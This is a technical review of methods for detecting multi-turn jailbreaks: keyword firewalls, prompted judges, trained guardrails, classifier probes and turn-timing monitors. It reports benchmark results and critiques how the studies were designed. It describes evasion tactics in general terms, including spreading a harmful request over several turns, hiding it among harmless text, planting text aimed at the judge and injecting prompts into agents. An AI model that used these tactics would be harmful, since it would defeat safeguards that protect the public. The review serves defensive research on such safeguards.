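The recall of 90.8%, at a false positive rate of 1.20%, depends heavily on how Corll built the attacks. No public collection of multi-turn attacks of this kind existed, so Corll extracted 5,529 sentences in four of the firewall's categories from a set of hostile prompts and assembled them into 579 conversations. Another nine were written by hand. The test therefore measures how well the formula combines matches when the attacks consist of the kinds of phrases the firewall looks for. The firewall caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which used innocent language. Corll left these collections out of the totals because pattern matching can't detect such attacks, whatever formula is applied afterwards.

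The effect of the persistence factor ρ also depends on how the test was built. When Corll raised ρ from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition and explains that a conversation in which every turn matches one category of weight 0.3 scores 0.3 + ρ, which reaches the threshold of 0.7 when ρ is 0.4. All such conversations cross it at the same value of ρ, so the size of the jump depends on how many of them the test contains. Real attacks would probably produce a jump of a different size, or none.

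Corll reports tuning the settings on one part of the data and testing them on a separate fifth of it. But the tuning chart and the final results both cover 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the entire collection. The settings may have been chosen using the same conversations that produced the final results.

The evidence on false alarms is better, since 10,000 of the harmless conversations came from real ChatGPT users. But Corll kept only conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic, which may have excluded some violent fiction. The 60 harmless conversations with one attack-like message add little evidence, because one match of weight 0.5 in four turns gives a score of 0.61, so the formula was bound to pass them unless a message matched several categories.

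### THRD: requests, history and replies

The formulas so far combine one kind of score. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine three kinds of evidence, all of which come from prompting a language model:

1. **The request:** the model rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk. Call this rating R.
2. **The history:** it reads the conversation and decides whether the user seems to be working towards something harmful.
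3. **The reply:** in riskier or later turns, it judges whether the assistant's answer could help someone do harm. This happens after the user has received the answer, so it affects only the next turn.

The risk score for a turn is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βA²).

H is a fixed positive number if the history looked unsafe at the previous turn and 0 otherwise. A is defined the same way for the previous reply. The constants α and β weight H and A. The factor in front of the root makes history count fully when the current message looks harmless (R = 1), half when R = 3, and not at all when R = 5, because such a message is alarming enough alone. The system adds a penalty if F hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns, so even a harmless chat with a constant score gets the penalty.

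The assistant answers normally up to 2.0, answers under safety constraints between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation without further checks.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with two automated multi-turn attack methods. Without a defence, between 73% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, the method and the set of harmful requests. With THRD, between 0.2% and 4.0% succeeded. The attacks weren't designed to get around THRD, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to do so might succeed more often.

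They then removed parts of the system and ran one attack method against Llama. Each row of the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without the reply check | 17.1% |
| Without the request rating | 25.4% |
| Without the history check | 26.1% |
| Without the history and reply checks | 33.3% |
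| No defence | 86.7% |

All three kinds of evidence matter, but the formula that combines them matters much less. In tests with the other attack method, Ma and colleagues replaced the square root with a sum, a maximum or a geometric mean, and changed how the weight of history depends on R. The attack's success rate stayed below 2% every time. Shuffling the turns before the history check also made little difference, raising the success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. The model seems to combine the turns mostly when it reads the history, before the formula is applied.

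The burden on harmless users looks small in the published figures. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. Accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 1.5 points. Many of the wrongful refusals came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

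But all of these tests use single questions, so they don't measure how the history check, the penalty or the permanent refusal affect a long harmless conversation. Suppose THRD wrongly refuses 2.8% of safe questions that sound dangerous, and each error is independent of the others. Someone who asks five such questions in one chat then has a 13% chance of triggering a refusal that lasts for the rest of the conversation. Ma and colleagues accept that permanent refusal may be too strict for a general-purpose assistant. In their test, it lowered the attack success rate by 3.6 percentage points.

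THRD is also slow. On a single graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, and the history check took most of that time.

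## Letting a model read the whole conversation

No rule based only on turn scores can tell the split request from the ordinary chat, or the one-time attacker from the novelist. A model that reads the text may be able to, and a good enough one could judge all six conversations correctly. The questions and answers in the split request combine into a forbidden procedure, while those in the ordinary chat are about a holiday. Unlike the one-time attacker, the novelist has talked about characters and a plot.

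Reading the whole conversation helps only if an attacker's conversation differs from a legitimate user's. An attacker can also claim to be writing a thriller, and a careful one will produce a transcript much like a real novelist's. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) assembles 48,339 attack conversations to train a detector. In about half of them, the user presented the request as part of respectable work, such as journalism, research or fiction.

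### Judges, guardrails and running states

The simplest option is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model given the transcript and instructions for deciding whether the conversation is harmful. It needs no training examples, and the service can change its policy by rewriting the instructions.

A guardrail can instead learn the task from labelled dialogues. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people label every turn of 2,177 dialogues for attack intent and severity, then trained a small model on the labels. When this guardrail detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message and leaves the response to the protected model. With GPT-4.1 as the protected model, three attack methods succeeded 83.3% of the time on average without a guardrail, 66.0% with the best ready-made guardrail, and 40.7% with the new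 one. But one of the three methods still succeeded 90% of the time against the new guardrail. GPT-4.1's accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, so the warnings probably interfered with harmless requests.

Judges and guardrails of this kind normally reread the transcript at every check. A compact model with a running state reads each new turn once and updates a fixed-size set of numbers that summarizes the conversation so far. The moving average does this with one number and a fixed formula, while a learned model uses thousands of numbers and an update rule learned in training.

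### Judging a reply together with its request

Anthropic's older safeguards used one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read the model's reply without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers could get past these classifiers by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by having the model word its answer so that it looked innocent without the request. Such tricks also make the protected model less accurate. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. Because the loss varies so much between tricks, the researchers expect attackers to find some that reduce accuracy less.

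A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes, and can stop the reply partway.

To compare the systems, Anthropic offered to pay testers for attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference. If both systems were equally easy to break, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the exchange classifier about one time in four.

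The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older system, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first stage checks everything but never refuses. It only passes suspicious exchanges to the second stage, so it can afford many false alarms. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's activations, and the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier:

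z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier,

where each z is a score in log-odds.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

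The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older one, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20. The newer designs are probably harder to break, although the later ones also use better underlying models and faced partly different questions. Outside experts using automated tools and considerable effort still found attacks on the two-stage version that worked across all the questions. Nobody in the testing programme found such an attack on the final version.

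In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the first generation in 2025. But their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so a closer comparison gives a reduction of about a third. The final system refused slightly more queries than the two versions before it but needed much less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

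The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ends in a refusal. If the system refused everything the probe flagged instead of escalating it, users would see about 110 times as many refusals.

These rates are per query. If errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless queries has a 2.5% chance of at least one refusal at a rate of 0.05%, and a 17% chance at 0.38%. Some of the refused queries were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower than the refusal rate.

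Training the probe raised a problem that affects any detector that has to judge an exchange before it ends. Each exchange had one label, but the probe gives a score at every token. If two exchanges began with the same harmless words and only one turned harmful, standard training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at token t in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. This weight is tiny where the average is low, so the probe learns to give a high score somewhere in a harmful exchange and low scores throughout a harmless one. This suits a service that acts on the maximum score.

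Cunningham and colleagues don't report results by conversation length, so their figures are more direct evidence for judging a reply in context than for any method of handling a request spread over fifty turns.

### Two detectors built for long attacks

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector with a running state, built by the AI security company Highflame. It handles each turn in three steps:

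1. A small language model turns the user's message into a list of numbers eₜ, giving more weight to words that matter for safety.
2. A recurrent network uses eₜ and its previous state hₜ₋₁ to compute a candidate state cₜ and a gate zₜ, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It then updates the state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·cₜ.
3. A classifier reads the new state together with eₜ and returns a probability of harm.

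The update has the same form as the exponential moving average, with the gate in place of the constant a, but the gate depends on the message and differs for each of the 2,048 numbers in the state. The network can therefore learn to leave some of these numbers almost unchanged during small talk, so harmless turns don't have to dilute earlier evidence. Because the classifier also receives eₜ directly, an openly harmful message can raise an alarm on its own, as it does under the maximum rule. But the encoder reads only the user's messages, so the state has no direct record of what the assistant revealed.

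Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. They report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, instead of a false positive rate, but one follows from the other:

false positive rate = recall × 210 × (1/precision − 1) / 800.

The table gives the results for DeepContext and five of the nine detectors they compared it with.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate per conversation, calculated |
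|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano as a prompted judge | 55% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 36% | 1.8% |

GPT-5 Nano makes the cleanest comparison, since it stopped about as many harmless users as DeepContext and caught far fewer attacks.

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector with two levels. The lower level encodes each message separately, producing a summary and a more detailed record of its words. The upper level processes the summaries in order, along with who wrote each message, and can look back at individual words. This saves a lot of computing. Comparing every token with every other in 24 messages of 256 tokens would take 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons per layer. Encoding the messages separately takes 24 × 256², or about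 1.6 million, and the upper level adds relatively little.

They tested it on 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless conversations.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same encoder, averaged summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

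The second row shows that dilution is a problem for summaries as well as scores. Each summary holds 768 numbers, far more information than one turn score, but averaging the summaries still made the detector miss three times as many attacks.

Neither study shows that a small trained detector is generally better at judging conversations than a large model. Both companies tested their own detectors. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on 98,626 conversations with much the same kinds of attacks as the test, although they removed overlapping ones. Claude apparently had no such examples. The source collections also differ on whether a failed attack counts as harmful, and a trained detector can learn each collection's convention, while a prompted judge has to guess it. DeepContext's training data similarly included other samples from three of the collections in its test.

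The two-level detector doesn't always read the whole conversation either. It keeps only the latest 24 messages (12 turns) and the first 256 tokens of each message. If the assistant revealed something dangerous 15 turns ago, that message is no longer in the detector's input.

### When length gives the answer away

Counting turns perfectly separates CoSafe's three-turn gradual attacks from its one-turn direct attacks (AUROC 1.0), so a high score on this comparison can badly mislead. Mishra and colleagues tested a hand-weighted sum of three signals: how far the topic has drifted from the start, how much the assistant has disclosed about people and organisations, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. The sum had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, where the direct attacks can't drift because they have only one turn. When they compared the same gradual attacks with harmless chats of three user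 turns, the AUROC fell to 0.083. The sum nearly always ranked the harmless chat as riskier, because everyday chats drift between topics more than these attacks do.

In another check, a threshold that the researchers had set on CoSafe flagged all 120 harmless chats. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, had an AUROC of only 0.659 on CoSafe, but both groups in CoSafe contain attacks, so a judge that looks for harm has good reason to give both high scores. The turn counter does well on this benchmark by making a distinction that no service needs.

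A detector may still rely on conversation length after the number of turns is removed from its inputs. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 gradual attacks and tried to predict which had succeeded. They represented each message as a point in space and measured the path from one message to the next. The AUROC was 0.991 with or without the turn count. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, and longer conversations have longer paths. When Ozmen and Majumdar cut all the conversations to six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They were separating successful attacks from failed ones, but a detector that separates attacks from harmless chats can also rely on length.

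Conversation length may also have helped DeepContext. The attacks in its test had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the harmless conversations, and a recurrent network can easily learn to count turns. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report how well length alone would have identified attacks. Hu and colleagues included 278 extended harmless conversations to discourage this shortcut, but they don't report a length-only result either. Their detector gave late messages up to 16 times as much attention in attacks as in harmless conversations, which they interpret as a learned sensitivity to escalation. Longer attacks could produce the same pattern, because short conversations end before late positions such as the 21st message.

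### What happens at equal length

Mishra and colleagues' own benchmark, CRA-Bench, removes this clue. It contains 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight user turns, half harmful and half harmless, on the same topics. To see which detectors had only learned certain phrases, they had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates behind the conversations. To test detectors on attacks written by people, they used 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 real harmless chats, all with three user turns.

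The table gives the AUROC on each. CRA-Net is a small recurrent network that takes as input the three signals above and a few others, such as reply length and a moderation score, but not the text itself. The two guardrails' results in the middle column come from a larger reworded set with five types of attack instead of three.

| Detector | Synthetic | Synthetic, reworded | Human-written attacks |
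|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not tested |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not tested | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not tested | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Hand-weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |

The models that read the text scored almost perfectly on the synthetic conversations, partly because these conversations are easy. Llama Guard 3's drop from 0.996 to 0.695 shows the risk of relying on synthetic tests, since its synthetic result gave no sign of the problem.

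One badly designed signal accounts for most of the sum's poor result of 0.598, so the result counts less against adding up evidence than it seems to. On the first synthetic set, the sum had an AUROC of 0.985 for split requests and 1.000 for attempts to wear down refusals. Its AUROC was only 0.159 for attacks that collected personal information, because the matching harmless chats were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names.

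The main risk of small trained detectors is that they can fail on attacks unlike their training examples, as CRA-Net's results show. Rewording alone cut its AUROC from 0.993 to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded sets, but neither version could handle unfamiliar types. When Mishra and colleagues left split requests out of the training data, CRA-Net's AUROC on the reworded split requests was 0.161, far worse than guessing. A prompted judge doesn't depend on training examples of each attack type, which is an advantage when attackers invent new methods.

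A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector either. CRA-Net ranked the human-written attacks above the harmless chats fairly well, but with the threshold set on the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. The scores had shifted, so that threshold was in the wrong place. Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on real harmless chats, which any service has in large numbers.

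Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 calls for some caution. The same table gives it a false positive rate of 100% at a recall of 90%, which would limit the AUROC to 0.95, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The attacks and the harmless chats also come from different sources, so a detector could do well by recognising how testers write. CoSafe is public, and DeepContext's developers trained on it, so other guardrails may have been trained on it too. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test, a much larger version of Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of attacks. It may have ranked those conversations better than its fixed labels suggest, but a service that used it as supplied would have relied on those labels.

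### Cost and long transcripts

Mishra and colleagues report that a GPT-4o-mini verdict costs about $0.0003 per conversation and takes one to three seconds. They conclude that a service can't use such a judge even at moderate scale. The cost doesn't seem to justify that conclusion, because a million verdicts would cost about $300. The delay is a more serious obstacle if it holds up every reply.

A judge needs more computation if it checks a live conversation after every turn. If the turns are about equally long, rereading everything each time in a conversation of n turns means reading 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 turns. This is (n + 1)/2 times as much as reading the conversation once at the end, or 4.5 times as much for 8 turns and 25.5 times for 50. Storing computations from earlier readings can avoid much of this extra work. DeepContext avoids rereading altogether and takes 19 milliseconds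 per turn.

A service can also save money by sending only suspicious conversations to the judge, but the first stage then limits what the judge can catch. If the first stage scores each message alone, the split request never scores above 0.1, so it is never sent to the judge, which could have detected it. The first stage therefore needs some access to the context too. Anthropic's probe has this access because the activations it reads already reflect the earlier text.

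Reading a whole transcript can make a model's verdict worse, even when the transcript fits into its context window. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four models either the full conversation or only the last five turns, and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Full conversation | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
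| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four models in the table did better with more text, and Azarafrooz's judge did better with 50 selected messages than with the complete log. But the four models are fairly small, and stronger ones may handle long text better. A five-turn window would also miss a request whose parts are spread over more than five turns.

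Few tests use very long conversations. The longest harmless conversation in Albrethsen and colleagues' test had 18 turns. Hu and colleagues' conversations ran to 102 messages, but their detector received at most 24 of them. Neither test can show how often a judge would wrongly flag someone who spends a hundred turns on a novel or a chemistry course.

### Verdicts that change with the question

Hu and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B judge each conversation three times, considering what the user really wanted, how much harm could follow, and whether the user was applying known tricks. Flagging a conversation when at least one judgment was positive gave a recall of 47.1% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. Requiring at least two positive judgments lowered these to 37.0% and 3.2%.

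The two rules differ only on conversations with exactly one positive answer, which made up 10.1% of the attacks and 2.6% of the harmless conversations. Requiring a second positive answer therefore removed nearly half the false alarms and about a fifth of the correct alarms. A judge's verdict evidently depends on how the service words the question, and a service that asks several questions needs a rule for combining the answers.

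The same judge may also give different answers to the same question about the same transcript. Hu, Albrethsen, Mishra and their colleagues don't report how often this happens. It matters most in live use, because if the service rereads the conversation after every turn and acts on the first positive verdict, it applies the maximum rule to the judge's verdicts. Random changes in those verdicts will then cause more false alarms as the conversation gets longer.

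### Reasons that are hard to check

A reviewer can't tell from a whole-conversation verdict alone which message led to it, as they could with a flag under the maximum rule, because the model may have responded to anything in the transcript. The model can explain its verdict, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. Kuo and colleagues, for example, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the human labels for each turn, had it write reasoning that would lead to them, and trained their guardrail on these explanations. The guardrail learned to produce plausible arguments for a verdict, so a reviewer can't assume it reached the verdict through those arguments.

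Running states are even harder to inspect. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could monitor the state instead of reading logs, but a reviewer can't tell from 2,048 numbers what the user asked for. Mishra and colleagues propose a report that lists which signals rose and when. The report is easy to read but only as good as those signals. Their refusal signal relies on keywords, and its warnings agreed with Llama Guard 3's labels in only 11.5% of 200 samples.

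It is more useful to require the judge to list the turns it relies on and describe what the user could do with them together. A reviewer can then check the claim against the transcript without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning. For a request split into five questions, the reviewer must decide whether the answers together make up a forbidden procedure, which may take an expert.

### Text written for the judge

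The judge reads everything the user types, so an attacker can address it directly, for example by claiming that the conversation is an authorised safety test or by planting text that imitates a policy. A classifier that reads one message at a time faces the same risk, but the planted text can affect only that message's score. When the judge reads a full transcript, the planted text can change how it interprets every other turn.

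The studies of DeepContext, the two-level detector and CRA-Bench don't test attackers who try to fool the detector, so their results apply only to those who try to fool the assistant and ignore the detector. Anthropic argues that its probe offers some protection, because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its final output. Cunningham and colleagues provide indirect support. On attacks from their testers, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. An attack that fools either the probe or the classifier will therefore less often fool the other too.

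A service could also show the judge only the assistant's replies, which an attacker controls less directly than the user's messages. But Anthropic's older system checked replies this way, and attackers got past it by having the model write answers that looked harmless when read without the request.

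## Choosing the moment to intervene

A service that checks conversations live has to decide both whether a conversation is harmful and at which turn to stop it. A judge can classify the conversation correctly and still stop it at the wrong turn. Suppose the user behind the split request gets the last missing answer at turn 5. If the judge flags the conversation at turn 6, the user already has the whole procedure. If it flags the conversation at turn 1, it is acting on a question that many harmless users also ask. Kim and colleagues' system holds back alerts when a heated discussion seems likely to calm down, but this helps only with flagging too early.

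### The harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues define the right moment by what the user could do with the answers. At each turn t, the assistant drafts a reply to the user's question. Before the user sees the draft, a monitor reads it together with the question and the conversation so far, and either passes or blocks it. Let xₜ be everything the monitor reads at turn t, and g the harmful goal behind the conversation. Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if the information in xₜ would be enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 if not. The harm-enabling turn is the first one at which delivering the draft would give the user enough:

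t* = min {t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}.

If there is no such turn, t* = ∞. That covers harmless conversations as well as attacks that never get far enough.

Because t* depends partly on the assistant's replies, it can differ between two attackers who ask the same five questions. It may be 5 if the assistant answers the last question with exact quantities and steps, but ∞ if the assistant gives only general advice. A monitor that reads only the questions gets the same input in both cases, so it can't block one conversation and allow the other.

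In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the user wants to build a phishing site that steals cryptocurrency. The first two questions are about how web applications protect transactions, and the answers are standard defensive advice. In the third, the user asks how to imitate those protections on a phishing site, and the draft reply contains usable details, so t* = 3. A GPT-5.2 monitor that read only the questions blocked the second one, which mentioned phishing. Another GPT-5.2 monitor and Qwen3Guard let all three replies through. The example is easier than a true split request because the user states the harmful purpose openly in the third question.

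### What bad timing costs

Let b be the turn at which the monitor blocks, with b = ∞ if it never does. Shen and colleagues treat choosing b as a stopping problem, in which the monitor sees each draft and then either ends the conversation or lets it continue. The value of the outcome depends on how b compares with t*.

| Outcome | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversation runs to its end | t* = ∞, b = ∞ | +u_ben |
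| Harmless conversation stopped | t* = ∞, b < ∞ | −c_fp |
| Attack blocked at the harm-enabling turn | b = t* < ∞ | +u_hit |
| Attack blocked too early | b < t* < ∞ | −c_early · (1 − φ) |
| Attack blocked too late or never | t* < ∞, b > t* | −c_miss |

Writing **1**[…] for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the monitor should maximise the average value

J = E( u_ben·**1**[t* = ∞, b = ∞] + u_hit·**1**[b = t* < ∞] − c_fp·**1**[t* = ∞, b < ∞] − c_miss·**1**[t* < ∞, b > t*] − c_early·(1 − φ)·**1**[b < t* < ∞] ).

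The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the conversation's usefulness that remains after an early block. One choice is φ = b/t*. If t* is 5, the penalty is 0.2·c_early for a block at turn 4 and 0.8·c_early for a block at turn 1. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for early blocks, and setting φ to 0 makes the penalty the same for all of them.

The penalty for early blocks is the most debatable part. Blocking an attacker early loses nothing of value, and c_fp already penalizes blocking harmless users whose conversations start the same way. A separate penalty makes more sense if some users form a harmful goal only partway through, or if the test contains too few harmless conversations to show whom early blocks would affect. If neither applies, a service could set c_early to zero and give full credit for a block at or before t*.

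Because J is an average, the best policy also depends on the base rate of harmful conversations. Half the conversations in Shen and colleagues' data are harmful, so a monitor trained on them will block too readily in ordinary use, where a smaller share are harmful, unless the designer raises c_fp.

### Training a monitor to stop in time

To train such a monitor, Shen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with t*. They started with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless requests used similar technical terms, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising vocabulary. For each harmful request, they generated conversations as follows:

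1. An automated attacker sends the assistant innocent-looking questions.
2. After each reply, a grader model that knows the harmful goal decides whether the user now has enough information.
3. If not, the attacker continues, or goes back to an earlier point and tries a different line of questions.
4. When the grader finds the information sufficient, the conversation ends, and that turn becomes t*.

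The same program questioned the assistant about each harmless request until it got a full answer. Running 20 conversations per request produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the information was sufficient at turn t* and insufficient one turn earlier.

The monitor, TurnGate, is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first stage of training taught it to label each turn "pass" or "block", with more weight on turns where a mistake would matter more. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing replies before t* and blocking at t*, and penalised early blocks, misses and false alarms. The reward for each decision also took later outcomes into account.

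The table gives results on requests that the researchers had kept out of training. The false positive rate is per conversation.

| Monitor | False positive rate | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at t* | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 39.1% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
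| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 35.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and replies | 17.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.7% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks in time, while the GPT-5.2 monitor that read the replies stopped 21.2% at a similar false positive rate. Training on labels for individual turns also helped, since the version trained on whole dialogues stopped more than twice as many harmless users.

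The second stage, reinforcement learning, mostly taught the monitor to block more attacks, not to find the right turn more precisely. It prevented many misses, but about two thirds of the additional blocks came too early. The share of timely blocks that fell exactly on t* dropped from 55% to 50%.

The experiment also doesn't show how much reading the replies contributes. Shen and colleagues didn't train a version of TurnGate that reads only the questions. The GPT-5.2 monitor that didn't see the replies caught far more attacks than the one that did, but it also stopped twice as many harmless users. The two monitors also had different instructions. One had to judge the purpose of all the questions together, and the other whether the current exchange produced harmful content. The argument for reading replies is sound, but a fair test would vary only whether the monitor sees them.

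A false positive rate of 16.6% would be too high for ordinary traffic. The harmless conversations in the test were chosen to resemble attacks, so the rate should be much lower for most users, but chemists and security engineers regularly have conversations like these. The test is also small. Although there are 16,000 dialogues in total, the held-out part covers only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless requests, with 20 variations of each.

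Monitors performed worse on a subject they weren't trained on. A monitor trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. On chemistry, the monitor trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of attacks, compared with 11.8% for the one trained on chemistry, and its false positive rate was 26.1%, compared with 2.6%. Covering a new kind of harm would probably require new labelled conversations.

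### The attacker's next attempt

In the formal problem, a block ends the conversation, but real attackers try again. Shen and colleagues also let the automated attacker interact with a live assistant protected by TurnGate and go back and change its questions after a block. The attacker achieved 26% of its goals with one round of five attempts and just under 68% with five rounds. If the rounds were independent and equally likely to succeed, the five-round figure would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. TurnGate still did better than the other monitors tested, the best of which let the attacker achieve about 77% of its goals after five rounds.

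Blocking exactly at t* is also a problem if the user can open a new chat. By then, the attacker has all but the last piece of the procedure and may need only one more innocent-looking answer, which a monitor that starts again with an empty history is unlikely to block. Blocking earlier would leave the attacker with more to collect, and a record across chats, such as Isak and Dressman's permanent list, would preserve the earlier evidence. Shen and colleagues present the single-conversation version as a proof of concept.

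### Crediting flags inside a harm window

With AI agents, harm can happen in stages, so there may be more than one acceptable moment to intervene. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built a test at the University of Oxford that gives a monitor credit if its first flag falls inside a harm window. The window is

W = [E, O_exec].

E is the first message in which the agent commits to any concretely harmful action. O_exec is the tool call that carries out the overall goal.

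In one transcript, the user leads an agent through stealing a company's financial data. The agent drafts a fake security email at message 14. At message 25, it commits to sending the email to employees, and it then collects their passwords and logs in as one of them. At message 68, it sends the data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 gets no credit because the agent has only written a draft, while a flag at message 67 gets full credit even though the agent has already collected the passwords. The score shows whether a monitor could have stopped the final theft, but not how much damage it would have prevented before then.

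The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. Some contain split requests, sometimes mixed with unrelated harmless tasks. Others contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. The rest are either harmless tasks or conversations in which the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used prompted language models and three were based on guardrails.

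The table shows four prompted monitors on split requests, all using Gemma 4 26B. An interval score is the share of harmful transcripts in which the first flag falls inside the window. Recall and the first interval score use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. For the first interval score, the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the test results. For the second, they set the threshold on a separate group of harmless transcripts and averaged the score over 500 random splits.

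| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Recall | Interval score, best threshold | Interval score, threshold set separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message: the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Full history: the purpose of all the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Full history: the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Suspicious quotes from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 35.9% |

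The full history clearly helped monitors separate harmful from harmless transcripts. On all nine models that ran both versions, the monitor that judged the tasks together had a higher AUROC than the one that read a single message. But of these four monitors, the one with the highest AUROC was the worst at flagging inside the window. Even the best interval score was just under 50% with Gemma and 53.8% with Qwen3.6 27B, a stronger model. With the threshold set separately, the one-message monitor beat both full-history monitors on timing.

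Judging from a single message worked as well as it did because these split requests aren't perfectly disguised. The agent often does something visibly harmful, such as sending the fake email, before the final step.

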